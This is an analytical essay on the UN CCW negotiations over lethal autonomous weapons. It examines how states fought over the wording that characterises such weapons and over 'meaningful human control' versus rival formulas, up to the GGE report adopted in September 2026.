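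The duty did not replace prohibitions. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) noted the positive obligations in the draft but also asked for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack human control. It added that the substance mattered more than the term states chose.

States also kept trying to define a category, but they defined it by function. The working characterisation of September 2026 covers a combination of weapons and other components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator, where the result is loss of life. ICRC (2026) had called the draft workable and the foundation for everything that followed. Sari is less satisfied, arguing in EJIL: Talk! that in a network of sensors and weapons, the components that make up the "system" can change with the circumstances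 and cannot always be determined in advance. Rosert and Sauer had predicted this sort of problem, but states still adopted a text.

Carpenter gave the opposite advice on the choice of forum. After the 2021 Review Conference ended with little more than an agreement to keep talking, she argued in World Politics Review that the failure cleared the way for a separate treaty, as earlier failures had for landmines and cluster munitions. She predicted that the next time governments met about a treaty, it would not be in Geneva. But the drafting stayed in Geneva. Automated Decision Research reports that Brazil's joint statement of September 2025 called for negotiations "within the CCW", and by the following August Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among the states prepared to negotiate on the draft.

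This supports only half of the recommendation. Rosert and Sauer wanted campaigners to stay in order to push for majority voting instead of the customary consensus, which they believe the convention permits. The parties still decided by consensus in November 2026, and The New Indian Express reports that Stop Killer Robots called the resulting mandate "watered-down".

The case for staying has also weakened by its own criteria. In 2020 Rosert and Sauer thought a move premature because only 30 states were calling for a ban, far short of the third of all states that research on norms treats as a critical mass. Midway through the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots announced in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* that support had passed that level. The two counts measure different things, since a state can favour binding rules without favouring a ban. Rosert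 and Sauer also wanted an influential government to lead, as Canada had done on landmines and Norway on cluster munitions.

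## The official name, LAWS, and the dispute over what it covers

The mandate that the CCW's parties gave their experts in 2013, as quoted by Digital Watch, was to discuss questions "related to emerging technologies in the areas of lethal autonomous weapons systems", not autonomous weapons as such. Later mandates kept almost the same phrase. Some delegations were still basing arguments on single words in that phrase when they met in Geneva on 31 August 2026 for their last week of drafting.

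### The mandate, word by word

The word "emerging" gives states a reason to leave out older weapons. China told the meeting that the talks should not cover long-existing technologies or conventional weapons that international law already regulates, according to the morning's transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). That reading would exclude landmines and many missile-defence systems, however little a person is involved in each shot. But the mandate doesn't say when a technology stops emerging. The Harpy, the standard example of an autonomous weapon, dates from the 1980s, and it would be odd to exclude it from the talks.

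The words "technologies in the area of" extend the subject beyond weapons to sensors and software. India objected that such components have more peaceful uses than military ones, and asked for a separate paragraph to protect civilian research. The vague wording also let a government discuss these technologies without conceding that lethal autonomous weapons existed, or that it owned any.

"Lethal" was the most disputed word in the name. Russia argued that the group had to include lethality in its description because the mandate did, and that a text covering weapons that only damage infrastructure would exceed what the parties had authorised. France and Austria replied that lethality is not a category in IHL.

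There is no agreed threshold for "autonomous". Engineers use the word for a machine that carries out a task without direct supervision, while philosophers tend to reserve it for an agent that makes genuine choices. A state that prefers the philosophers' meaning can truthfully say it has no autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood (2026) discuss both uses in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* and quote the ICRC's observation that no clear technical distinction separates "automated" from "autonomous".

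The remaining term, "weapons systems", raises the question of where a system ends. Russia wanted to cover systems whose launcher, target selection and command sit in separate units. Israel feared that this would also cover outside sources of information that a weapon merely uses, and proposed limiting the text to a weapon's "integral" components. Lundgren and Wood point out that under NATO's definition, even the personnel can be part of a weapon system.

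### Four definitions and two weapons

The US Department of Defense's policy on these weapons, Directive 3000.09, covers any weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. The ICRC uses nearly the same definition, based on autonomy in the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. Lundgren and Wood call this the standard view and find that campaigners and academics hold it too.

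The British Ministry of Defence adopted a much narrower definition in 2017. Its doctrine on unmanned aircraft required an autonomous system to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". The ministry loosened this requirement in 2022, but its definition is still narrower than the American one.

China's list of five characteristics dates from 2018. China used it in a 2022 working paper to describe the weapons it would prohibit, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), by Gerald Mako of Cambridge University. A weapon would have to have all five characteristics at once: it is lethal, allows no human intervention, cannot be stopped, has indiscriminate effects, and evolves in ways that nobody controls.

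The table applies these definitions to the Harpy and to a close-in weapon system, an automatic gun on a warship that shoots down incoming missiles seconds before they hit.

| Definition | Harpy searching an area for radars | Close-in gun in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Yes, because it picks the radar itself | Yes, even if a sailor can override it |
| ICRC | Yes | Yes |
| UK, 2017 | No, because it matches a signal without understanding anyone's intent | No, for the same reason |
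| China's five characteristics | No, because it looks for one kind of signal and does not evolve | No, because the crew can switch it off |

Lundgren and Wood confirm the first two rows, since they count anti-radiation missiles, missile interceptors and landmines under the standard view. The other two rows follow from the wording of the definitions. So two of the definitions cover anti-radiation missiles and missile interceptors, which armed forces have had for decades, and the other two cover neither.

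### Whether to settle the scope first

China says it supports a binding instrument, but only "when conditions are ripe", which Mako explains means after states have agreed on definitions and scope. This condition suits a government in no hurry, but it is also reasonable, because a state can't judge what it would give up under a rule until it knows which of its weapons the rule covers. Czechia raised this concern without opposing the process. It worried that a loosely worded text would automatically cover air defences and the active protection systems that shield vehicles, both of which have to react faster than a person can.

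Others have the opposite worry, that a state can choose a definition no weapon meets and then condemn whatever would. Lundgren and Wood accuse Britain of this. Britain said in its 2017 doctrine that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Under its definition, every other country could have said the same. Mako makes a similar charge against China. The five characteristics in China's definition leave out many capabilities it is developing, and a weapon that lacks even one of the five needs only "appropriate" human involvement. Existing law already forbids indiscriminate weapons, so a ban on this category would restrict China very little.

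Critics of autonomous weapons can also build their conclusions into a definition. Lundgren and Wood's main example comes from Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, who define an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent that can change its own internal states and may also be able to change its own rules. Lundgren and Wood argue that no army could properly test such a weapon, so every weapon that fits the definition would be illegal from the start. Their reading is harsh, since the definition doesn't require that a weapon be able to change its rules. But they are right that a definition can settle a question before states have debated it.

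Some delegations tried to get round the problem by agreeing on a "characterisation" first and a definition later. Pakistan told the August meeting that no instrument under the convention had begun with a perfect description of its subject. It said a characterisation need not be watertight because it neither permits nor prohibits anything. Norway wanted to err on the side of breadth because a text is easier to narrow than to widen. A year earlier, the campaign Stop Killer Robots had given the same advice in *Box I* (2025), asking states to keep a broad description and leave the definition to treaty negotiations.

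### "Identify" comes back

Even a characterisation proved difficult. *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW* (Varella, 2024) reports that it was the main subject of debate in August 2024, when the chair's drafting had barely begun. At the September 2025 session, the chair issued revised versions of the characterisation on two consecutive days, then a note on the weapons' critical functions on the third. These appear in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

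One dispute was about which functions a weapon must perform itself. The chair had dropped "identify" from the list, then restored it in the draft of December 2025, which required a system to be able to "identify, select, and engage a target". If the "and" means that a weapon must perform all three functions, one that leaves identification to a person falls outside the text. The chair tried to address this with a new subparagraph in the GGE on LAWS draft, under which a system stays within the characterisation even if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some observers doubted this was enough.

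Norway had wanted identification to be only one of several alternatives, and it called the change a big concession. Italy, by contrast, thought autonomy in all three functions was what makes a weapon a LAWS.

South Africa wanted the definition to go further and require that a system be able to "positively identify" its target, which it thought would ensure some reliability. Norway replied, according to United Nations transcripts, that a weapon too crude to do this is more worrying than one that can, and that the proposal would exclude the cruder weapon from the talks. Reliability is better treated as a requirement for these weapons than as part of their definition.

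### "Lethal" moves into the first sentence

The chair had sought a compromise on lethality. The drafts kept "lethal" in the name but added a clause under which a system is not excluded merely because it can be used without killing anyone. Stop Killer Robots welcomed an early version of this clause but wanted the eventual treaty to drop the word, because "lethality is an effect rather than a characteristic of a weapons system". The December 2025 draft omitted an earlier definition of "lethal". Acheson reports that the chair explained this change to observers the following month.

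In August the United States, Russia, India and Israel asked for lethality in the opening sentence as well. Switzerland and Norway opposed this. That afternoon the chair inserted the words "with lethal force" and said he needed them to get consensus, according to the day's second transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

Panama asked what "lethal force" meant, and whether an autonomous weapon would now fall outside the text if a civilian it hit lost a limb but survived. Brazil suggested "physical force" instead, and Switzerland simply "force". South Korea saw no contradiction, because the opening sentence would describe what a system could do and the later clause would deal with cases in which nobody died. Even Russia disliked "lethal force", which it said international law does not define, and suggested "lethal consequences". But Norway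 had pointed out that morning that if the definition depended on consequences, nobody could tell whether a weapon was a LAWS until somebody had fired it.

The wording the GGE adopted on 4 September, in paragraph 25 of its report, includes something from both sides. It refers to engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life", which is close to what Russia wanted. But the system only has to be "capable of" doing so, which answers Norway's objection.

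This is one of the few places where the official name demonstrably affected the drafting. Russia could appeal to the word "lethal", which every party had accepted years before, and its opponents had to work around it because they could not remove it. If the mandate had said only "autonomous weapons systems", the same governments might still have wanted a narrower text, but they would have needed a different argument.

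### What a weapon can do and what it is for

China wanted the text to cover only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". It gave the example of a system that marks or lights up targets on a battlefield, which could hit and kill someone in extreme circumstances. China thought it absurd to treat such a system as a lethal weapon for that reason.

Israel also preferred "designed to", arguing that the CCW's protocols already define weapons by their design and that intended use is central when a state reviews a new weapon. India leaned toward the same wording but did not insist on it. It also warned against adding "primarily", a word that had caused disputes over the protocol on incendiary weapons.

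In reply, the chair cited the German 88-millimetre gun, which was built to shoot at aircraft but proved to be an excellent anti-tank weapon. Norway added that design intent is hard to prove, and Ireland called China's test a loophole. Engineers design most weapons to produce a physical effect, not specifically to kill people, so the test would have narrowed the subject to anti-personnel weapons.

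Before the GGE adopted the report, the chair read several understandings into the record. He said the characterisation does not depend on what a system was designed to do or on its "primary function". According to the United Nations transcript, he also said that the group had considered proposals framed in those terms and had not adopted them. The words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, including the manner of the attack.

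China could have blocked the text over this point, which it had pressed until the final week, so letting the text pass was a real concession. The following week, China welcomed the report's adoption, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the conference's preparatory meeting. However, a chair's spoken statement carries less weight than agreed text, and a delegation that regrets the outcome could try to reopen the question in the negotiations.

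### When the operator has already chosen

The two sentences in the first subparagraph of paragraph 25 are in tension. Under the first, a system remains a LAWS even if people have determined "a set of potential targets" for it. Under the second, it is not a LAWS if the personnel carrying out the attack have determined the specific target or "specific group of targets". Brazil understood the second sentence as meant to exclude fire-and-forget missiles, which armies have long used.

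Pakistan pointed out that, in practice, armed forces pick out groups of targets by their characteristics, so the second sentence could cancel the first. The ICRC feared that a "group" might mean tanks in general, and it asked for "group of specific targets" instead. The chair kept his word order but recorded an understanding that largely meets the objection. Under that understanding, a specific group is one that the personnel have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. If they name only a class of objects and the system selects targets within it, the system still falls under the characterisation.

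Brazil also worried that a loitering munition ordered to hit one specific target might search for it for hours or days while the situation on the ground changed. It therefore wanted the exclusion to apply only if the personnel had also determined the time and circumstances of the attack. The chair tried the phrase "and the moment of engagement", which Pakistan called the most important improvement in the draft. Britain preferred "circumstances". It objected that nobody fixes the precise moment at which a mine, a loitering munition or a precision-guided bomb engages its target, so the text would cover munitions already in use. Türkiye opposed any addition, because it would make loitering munitions count as LAWS even when a person had designated the target. The understandings the chair recorded on 4 September cover the choice of targets but do not mention time.

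Paragraph 25 classifies the Harpy less neatly than any of the four older definitions does. If the crew sends it to search a valley for any radar of a certain type, it is a LAWS, provided the strike could kill the people at the radar. If the crew launches it at a battery they have already located, it probably isn't. So although the chair emphasized capability, the classification depends partly on how people use the weapon.

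Lundgren and Wood argue that a system built to hit only objects is still "capable of" causing loss of life, because falling debris can kill people. Read literally, the text therefore covers close-in guns, which normally fire at missiles with nobody on board. Norway did not mind this, since it thinks such guns raise no particular concerns about human control and that the rules can treat them accordingly. States that object can rely on the last subparagraph, which allows later changes and the exclusion of particular types of system.

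### Consensus without agreement?

Aurel Sari put this question in the title of his EJIL: Talk! post on the report. He objects to the phrase "operating together", which replaced "functionally integrated" in the last week. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it. Sari argues that the older wording clearly excluded the station, because it covered only components with a meaningful link to the weapon, and that "operating together" is looser. The chair maintained that the two phrases mean the same thing and that the new one only avoids a term that delegations understood in different ways.

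Sari thinks the capability test makes the problem worse. If a sensor belongs to a weapon system because it *could* feed into an attack, states might have to subject it to a legal review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Sari does not say this would be bad, only that it is unclear whether anyone intended it. His point shows a drawback of the chair's method, which was to get past the delegations' argument over "functionally integrated" by choosing vaguer wording.

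Delegations acknowledged that they were postponing questions. Norway said the relation between the two sentences on chosen targets was not entirely clear, and called this "constructive ambiguity". Delegations also disagreed about what the text was for. Türkiye accepted paragraph 25 only as "descriptive" and repeated that the group's work should not become the basis for a legally binding instrument. A few days after the adoption, Russia said it still saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. Austria wanted to use the same report as the basis for negotiating a protocol, although, according to the United Nations transcript, it complained that a few delegations had forced through fundamental changes at the last minute.

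Sari is right that much remains unsettled, but "without agreement" goes too far on the question of scope. In 2014 France and the United States thought it too early to define these weapons at all. By 2026 they had accepted, together with Russia and China, a description that can cover weapons already in service and does not depend on what the manufacturer says a weapon is for. The description imposes no obligations, which made it easier to accept. The same governments may scrutinize it much more closely once a prohibition depends on it.

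The distinction between a characterisation and a definition mattered greatly to the delegations but was soon lost outside the talks. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that nearly 130 countries had agreed on a text "defining" the weapons, and added that critics call them "killer robots".

### The case for several definitions

Lundgren and Wood think the search for one definition is a mistake. They compare the task to defining a yellow Labrador. A geneticist needs to know about particular genes, while a hunter needs to know that the dog fetches birds. Neither definition is wrong. They want states to start from a broad base definition and add terms to suit each purpose.

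Their base definition stays close to the American directive, with two corrections. It covers only "machine-based" systems, because soldiers and trained attack dogs can also select and engage targets. It also classifies a system by what it can do "if properly functioning", so that a weapon is still covered when it malfunctions. The additions specify details such as the level of autonomy, the tasks it applies to, and whether the weapon targets people or objects. A rule about swarms could add a term for swarming, and a rule about cyber operations could leave out physical force.

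On this view, the GGE's wording is too broad to be more than a starting point. Lundgren and Wood would call a weapon "lethal" only if it was designed to kill, since almost anything can kill, even a hammer. Their position is close to the one China and Israel took in Geneva and faces the same objections. A manufacturer can describe its design purpose however it likes, and armies find new uses for old weapons. A court or an inspector could more easily establish what a machine can do than what it was designed to do.

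Adding terms would also be difficult in practice. Delegations needed almost three years to agree on one description, and because the body decides by consensus, any government could object to each new term. Purpose-built definitions can also serve political ends, as the British one did. Lundgren and Wood propose keeping the base definition neutral and asking governments to be honest about what they want from a definition, but negotiators would find that honesty difficult.

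Even so, the GGE's text already works somewhat as they recommend, with a general description first and separate rules after it. Sri Lanka called paragraph 25 a neutral characterisation of all LAWS, whatever they target, and wanted a later paragraph to ban those that target people. That ban would need a narrower term, and negotiators would then have to decide whether a weapon that targets tanks, and kills the crews inside, is "anti-personnel".

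## "Meaningful human control" and its rivals

Describing the weapons does not settle what people must do when they use them. Since 2014 the best-known answer in Geneva has been that people must keep "meaningful human control", which Article 36 proposed in a 2013 paper about British policy on unmanned systems. The GGE's drafts worded the same duty differently, and delegations were still rearranging that wording in the last week of the talks.

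### From a British policy paper to Geneva

From the start, Article 36 used "meaningful human control" to describe both a duty for people who use weapons and a test of which weapons nobody should build. It asked the British government to "commit to, and elaborate, meaningful human control over individual attacks". It also asked the government not to develop systems that "could undertake attacks without meaningful human control". Masoud Zamani quotes both passages in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025).

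Zamani finds this confusing. The two uses are compatible, since a weapon that makes a duty impossible to fulfil is an obvious candidate for a ban. But a government could endorse the phrase without revealing whether it wanted a duty, a ban or both. The word "control" was also misunderstood. According to Zamani, one contributor to the early work later explained that it meant "a set of processes and rules, rather than physical control over weapons systems".

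The phrase spread quickly all the same. By the first expert meeting in May 2014, it was already what Zamani calls a "mantra" in the literature. AI researchers then used it in an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute. At the GGE's March 2023 session, more of the states that wanted a treaty began to propose it as a legal requirement. Humanitarian organisations never stopped using it. Three days before the Review Conference ended in November 2026, the ICRC urged states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to "preserve meaningful human control over the use of force".

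### What Article 36 meant by it

Article 36 gave its fullest explanation of the idea in April 2016, in a background paper that its managing partner, Richard Moyes, wrote for the third expert meeting. He started from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. He concluded that some human control is necessary and that it must be substantial. He called this threshold "meaningful" and deliberately did not specify where it lay.

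He proposed four elements by which to judge it:

- The technology should be predictable and reliable, and its users should be able to understand how it works.
- The user needs accurate information about the intended outcome, the weapon and the place of use, including what the weapon will recognise as a target and whether civilians are nearby.
- A person must exercise judgement and act in time, with some possibility of intervening later.
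- Accountability should extend beyond the commander to those who build and maintain the system and those who supply the information.

Area and time matter because they affect how much the user can know. If the surroundings are equally complex, humans have less control over a weapon that searches a larger area for longer, because people and vehicles come and go and the commander's intentions may change. Moyes gave no maximum for either. A wide stretch of open sea might be easier to understand than a small area on land.

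The words "over individual attacks" reflected a legal argument. IHL requires people, not machines, to make certain judgements about each attack, such as whether the target is military and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. An attack can include several strikes, but it must have some limits in space and time. Moyes feared that armies with autonomous weapons would be tempted to stretch those limits, until a commander could approve a day of strikes across a whole region as one "attack". The rules would still be in force, but the commander's judgement would be too general to protect anyone. Later users often shortened the phrase to control over "the use of force", as the ICRC did in 2026, which makes this part of the argument easy to miss.

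Moyes considered "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" and "necessary" as alternatives to "meaningful", but said each would be just as vague until states worked out what control had to consist of. He preferred "meaningful" because it was broad and suggested human meaning rather than a merely administrative or technical requirement. He thought "appropriate" tied the standard to a context, while "effective" and "sufficient" drew attention to outcomes instead of an overarching principle. He then advised delegations not to get stuck on the adjective. His objection to "appropriate" turned out to matter most, because the United States wanted a standard that varied with context and the GGE's drafts later used the term "context-appropriate" for judgement and control.

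### The case for the phrase

Delegations could discuss "meaningful human control" before they had agreed on what an autonomous weapon was. Moyes argued that it is hard to hold a coherent conversation about many different technologies, some of them hypothetical, but easier to describe the human role that they might remove. A government that denied having any such weapons could still explain what it expected its officers to decide, and so could one that expected great military benefits from autonomy.

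He even suggested a working definition of LAWS on this basis, as weapons with elements of autonomy that operate without the necessary human control. This would have built the conclusion into the definition, and states did not adopt it. The GGE's eventual description refers only to what a system can do without a human operator's intervention and deals with the human role separately.

Supporters also defend the vagueness. Article 36 called the phrase "a space for discussion and negotiation", and presented it as a way to structure the debate rather than settle it. If this worked, later texts should be more specific, and to some extent they are. The table compares three points from the 2016 paper with the UN Secretary-General's July 2024 list, compiled from states' submissions and summarised by Zamani, and with the December 2025 draft.

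| Article 36, 2016 | States' submissions, 2024 | GGE on LAWS draft, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The user understands the weapon and its surroundings | Sufficient information about the weapon's capabilities and the context | Testing, training and an understanding of the weapon's capabilities and limits |
| A larger area and a longer duration reduce control | Ability to restrict duration, area and scale | Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements |
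| Potential for timely intervention | Ability to interrupt or deactivate the system | Timely deactivation, a self-destruct or similar mechanism, or both |

The similarity between the lists suggests that the phrase helped to set the agenda, but does not prove it. Armies already restrict where and for how long they use many weapons, and the ICRC told the GGE in September 2026 that the measures in the draft reflected existing military practice. Negotiators might have arrived at much the same list by asking officers how they already use weapons.

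Campaigners kept using the phrase to connect these measures. Without some general idea behind them, training rules, time limits and off switches would look like unrelated technical precautions. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (March 2026) argued that accountability requires meaningful human control. In another statement on the draft, the group called an adequate understanding of a system's effects a key component of such control.

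### The case against it

Zamani argues that after more than a decade the phrase still sets no clear, enforceable standard. The 2024 list mixes a legal result (compliance with IHL) and technical features such as the ability to change a system's mission. It also treats very different systems alike. Some munitions cannot be recalled after launch, but it is relatively easy to establish who launched them. Software that plans operations in place of a military staff is harder to judge, because there may be a long gap between a person's decision and the strike. Zamani asks whether the phrase forbids such software or merely requires a way to switch it off.

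He adds that a demand for control can create risks if armies try to meet it with a remote link. The remote control of Russia's Uran-9 combat robot often malfunctioned in Syria. He concludes that the phrase is useful for designing weapons and reviewing their legality, but not as a test for soldiers in combat.

Article 36 could fairly reply that it never claimed to offer a finished standard. That reply was stronger in 2016, when governments were only exploring the subject. In 2026 they were drafting possible rules, and a court cannot apply a term that only provides a space for discussion.

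Critics also complain that states use the same words for opposite policies. In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, an opinion article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Holland Michel (2026) writes that those who want a total ban may take meaningful control to mean that a person's hand stays on the trigger. Others would accept an engineer writing part of the targeting software as meaningful control, even if the weapon then makes its own choices in battle.

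The discussion of the GGE's report in September 2026 shows this even without the word "meaningful". Russia said that human control helps to ensure compliance with IHL, but that states should decide its forms and methods for themselves, according to a United Nations transcript. Austria told the same meeting that humans must always remain in control. A listener could not have known from their shared support for human control that the two governments disagreed about whether there should be new rules.

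Counts of support are unreliable for a related reason. Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani write in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) that in March 2026 over 70 states backed a binding standard of either "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, also counts over 70 states, but as willing to negotiate on the basis of the draft. A state could be willing to negotiate while hoping to change the draft's wording on the human role.

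### "Mindful" human control

Holland Michel would keep "human" and "control" and replace "meaningful" with "mindful". He objects that meaningful control, as the proposed rules describe it, is passive. An army could set up a responsible chain of command and install an off switch, and the person in charge could still pay no attention. Mindful control would require users to be "present, conscious, and undistracted" when they decide to use force. They would also have to notice their own limits, such as tiredness, bias or a lack of information.

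He suggests some practical uses. A weapon's interface could make an operator check other sources for signs of civilians near a target before approving an autonomous attack. After a harmful incident, investigators could ask whether the user had been attentive or had trusted the AI uncritically.

The proposal identifies a real gap, because most measures in the drafts concern the weapon and the organisation around it, not the user's attention. But Holland Michel's claim that mindfulness sets a measurable standard is doubtful. Investigators can establish whether a weapon had a time limit more easily than whether its operator's mind was wandering. He also writes that nobody can rush a mindful act. That is a problem for air defence, because threats may arrive within seconds, as Singapore reminded the GGE. He concedes that it may be too late to change the vocabulary and offers mindfulness as a way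 to judge whether control is meaningful.

Holland Michel attributes much of the deadlock to the word "meaningful". The December 2025 draft did not contain that word, yet delegations still argued about "control", which nouns "human" should qualify, and whether the measures were compulsory. Arguing over "meaningful" may have wasted time, but the word was not the main obstacle by then.

### The American case for "appropriate levels of human judgment"

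The American formula is slightly older than Article 36's. It comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and updated in 2023. As Mako and Al-Thani explain, the directive requires that commanders and operators of an autonomous weapon be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

The argument for it starts from IHL, which already requires people to distinguish military targets from civilians, decide whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and take precautions. The United States agrees that nobody can pass responsibility for these judgements to a machine. But IHL has no general rule that a person must control the weapon itself from launch to impact. An artillery shell is not unlawful just because the gun crew cannot steer it or call it back. In the American view, "control" would therefore add a requirement. An army could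 follow every existing rule on targeting and still break the new one by not supervising the machine closely enough.

The United States also thinks the word "control" draws attention to the wrong issue. In a submission that Zamani quotes, it told the UN that a focus on control "would obscure rather than clarify the genuine challenges". Lawyers who concentrate on the technical link between a person and a machine may lose sight of whether the commander made a sound decision and can answer for it.

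"Appropriate" is deliberately flexible. In the same submission, the United States argued that some functions "might be better performed by a computer than a human being". Mako and Al-Thani give the example of a defensive counter-drone system under heavy attack, which may need less real-time human input than a loitering munition over a city. The United States fears that a fixed standard would slow its forces against enemies who didn't follow it.

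The ICRC accepts part of this reasoning. In the GGE's last week, it agreed that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over a weapon, but maintained that people must control the weapon's *effects* in a specific attack, meaning they must be able to anticipate, direct and limit them. The American objection is therefore strong against a rule requiring someone to supervise the weapon throughout, but much weaker against a rule requiring control over its effects, which in the ICRC's view existing law already requires.

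The drawback of this flexibility is that the army using the weapon also decides what level of judgement is appropriate. Mako and Al-Thani present the American case with some sympathy, but worry about how it would work in a long war. Their example is Lavender, an Israeli system that generated tens of thousands of potential human targets in Gaza. They write that operators often spent only twenty seconds on a target before authorising a strike and did little more than rubber-stamp the system's recommendation. They acknowledge that Israel's systems and rules of engagement differed markedly from American doctrine.

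Lavender is a difficult case for both sides because a person did authorise the strikes. A rule that required only human approval would have allowed them. The case comes close to Moyes's second premise, in which a person presses "fire" without understanding why. Requiring "judgment" or "control" does not prevent this unless someone specifies how much time and information the person must have.

American practice may also be closer to "control" than American diplomacy suggests. Mako and Al-Thani read the directive as requiring that commanders and operators be able to understand a system, intervene, and override it when necessary. If they are right, the United States already requires of its own forces much of what other governments want, and it objects mainly to an international obligation to do so.

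### The wording in the drafts

The early drafts treated control and judgement separately. The version of 26 July 2024, which Article 36 (2024) annotated, had one sentence stating that "control with regard to weapon systems is needed" and another beginning "human judgement is essential". By November the draft treated "human control and judgement" as essential, according to Digital Watch. The chair then put judgement first, and in 2025 he circulated a background paper on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This compromise took "appropriate" and "judgement" from the American vocabulary and "control" from the other side.

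In the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025, such judgement and control "is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of LAWS comply with international law, "in particular IHL". States "should" ensure it through five measures:

- a responsible chain of command, with a human assessment of legal obligations
- effects that users can anticipate and control, including through limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements
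- mission parameters that the system cannot significantly change without human intervention
- timely deactivation, a self-destruct or similar mechanism, or both
- a defined perimeter and a restriction to military objects

A separate paragraph extended the duty across the weapon's life cycle. The draft did not specify a maximum duration or area, and it used "should" rather than the stronger "must".

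In March 2026 the United States refused to accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Varella reports that many delegations thought this wording would not protect civilians or uphold the law. Pakistan questioned the American test of whether a term already appears in international humanitarian law. It wanted delegations to ask whether the safeguards could deal with the problems of this century.

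The American alternative would have shifted the duty towards the conduct of the people involved. Pakistan explained the difference when the GGE met again at the end of August, according to a United Nations transcript: "Care is a standard of conduct and capacity is something different." A commander who acts carefully and in good faith with a weapon that nobody can stop has complied with a rule that requires only care. If the rule requires the capacity to carry out a judgement, compliance also depends on the weapon's design.

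By then the chair had put the wording on the human role in paragraph 36 of his draft report. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement of 1 September, asked delegations to keep four of the paragraph's components: a responsible chain of command, operational limits, human authority over changes to the mission, and a way to deactivate the weapon. The chair also circulated a revision that spread the subject over four paragraphs, one of which listed contextual factors to consider, and reversed the phrase to "control and human judgment".

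Changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment" set off a long debate. The new order meant that "human" no longer described "control". Human Rights Watch wanted "human" to apply to both nouns. Pakistan warned that the change could suggest that a machine might control itself. Britain preferred the new order, arguing that human mechanisms are only part of the controls an army needs. Israel supported it because the old wording could imply that a person had to control the system throughout its operation. Greece, Canada and Norway disliked the change but could accept it if the rest of the text made the human role clear.

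The next sentence in the chair's revision caused more difficulty. It allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from an attack's anticipated effects that the attack would comply with IHL. Pakistan pointed out that "provided" might make this determination a substitute for control. A state could decide in good faith beforehand that an attack would be lawful and then have no further duty, whatever the weapon did. Norway objected that circumstances may change after activation, and that IHL requires constant care to spare civilians. Israel objected for the opposite reason, that the sentence might require a human determination each time someone used a weapon, which it said IHL does not require.

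Ireland proposed that people should remain able to put their judgement into effect throughout the system's operation. Singapore thought this implied constant human control and contradicted the idea of autonomy. Norway disagreed, reading the proposal to mean that if the law requires a judgement at some point, a person must be able to apply that judgement to the system at that point.

In March the United States had refused to accept "human control" at all, but by this stage it was using the word "control". Pakistan welcomed an American suggestion that people should give effect to their judgements through direct or indirect control, including through measures taken before they use the weapon. The word was easier to accept when it was qualified as "direct or indirect" and could be separated from "human", though the American view of what the law requires had not obviously changed.

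### What the September report kept

The GGE adopted its report on 4 September with the reversed phrase. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair presented it the following week and described a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". He added that the report specified how people exercise this control and judgement and listed relevant measures.

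Since the December draft, "human" had moved from the front of the phrase to its second half, and "context-appropriate" no longer introduced it. The December reference to law, "international law, in particular IHL", could include human rights law generally, whereas the new wording followed an American proposal from the last week. Norway thought the proposal meant much the same, because human rights law can also apply during armed conflict. Israel wanted to mention only IHL but was willing to consider the proposal.

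The wording was again close to that of the July 2024 draft, which also used "control" without an adjective and "human judgement". But delegations had since spent two years discussing the measures attached to it. Türkiye commented on paragraph 36D, which concerns changes to a weapon's mission, so at least one of the December measures survived in some form.

Türkiye put its interpretation on record a few hours before the adoption. It said that the references to control and human judgement did not go beyond existing IHL and did not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. According to the United Nations transcript, it also understood paragraph 36D to allow autonomous functions, including for self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a person had authorised earlier.

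A single state's statement does not settle what a consensus text means, and "no new standard" can lead to different conclusions. The ICRC, too, had said that control over effects follows from existing IHL, but it concluded that the measures were a minimum and that none was optional. Israel and Canada regarded them as tools to choose from according to the circumstances. Norway had praised the opening words of the chair's list as "quite clever" because they made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. The most practical part of the text was thus another case of constructive ambiguity.

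Supporters of stronger rules were divided over the result. Human Rights Watch thought the report was sufficient to begin negotiations. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), in the South Korean magazine 한겨레21, was more pessimistic, and its summary says that wording on human control and protection had dropped out. The chair's account shows that a requirement of control remained, but the magazine was right that the change of wording mattered to those who wanted "human control" stated plainly. UNODA listed a side event in the final week with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

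### One attack under each formula

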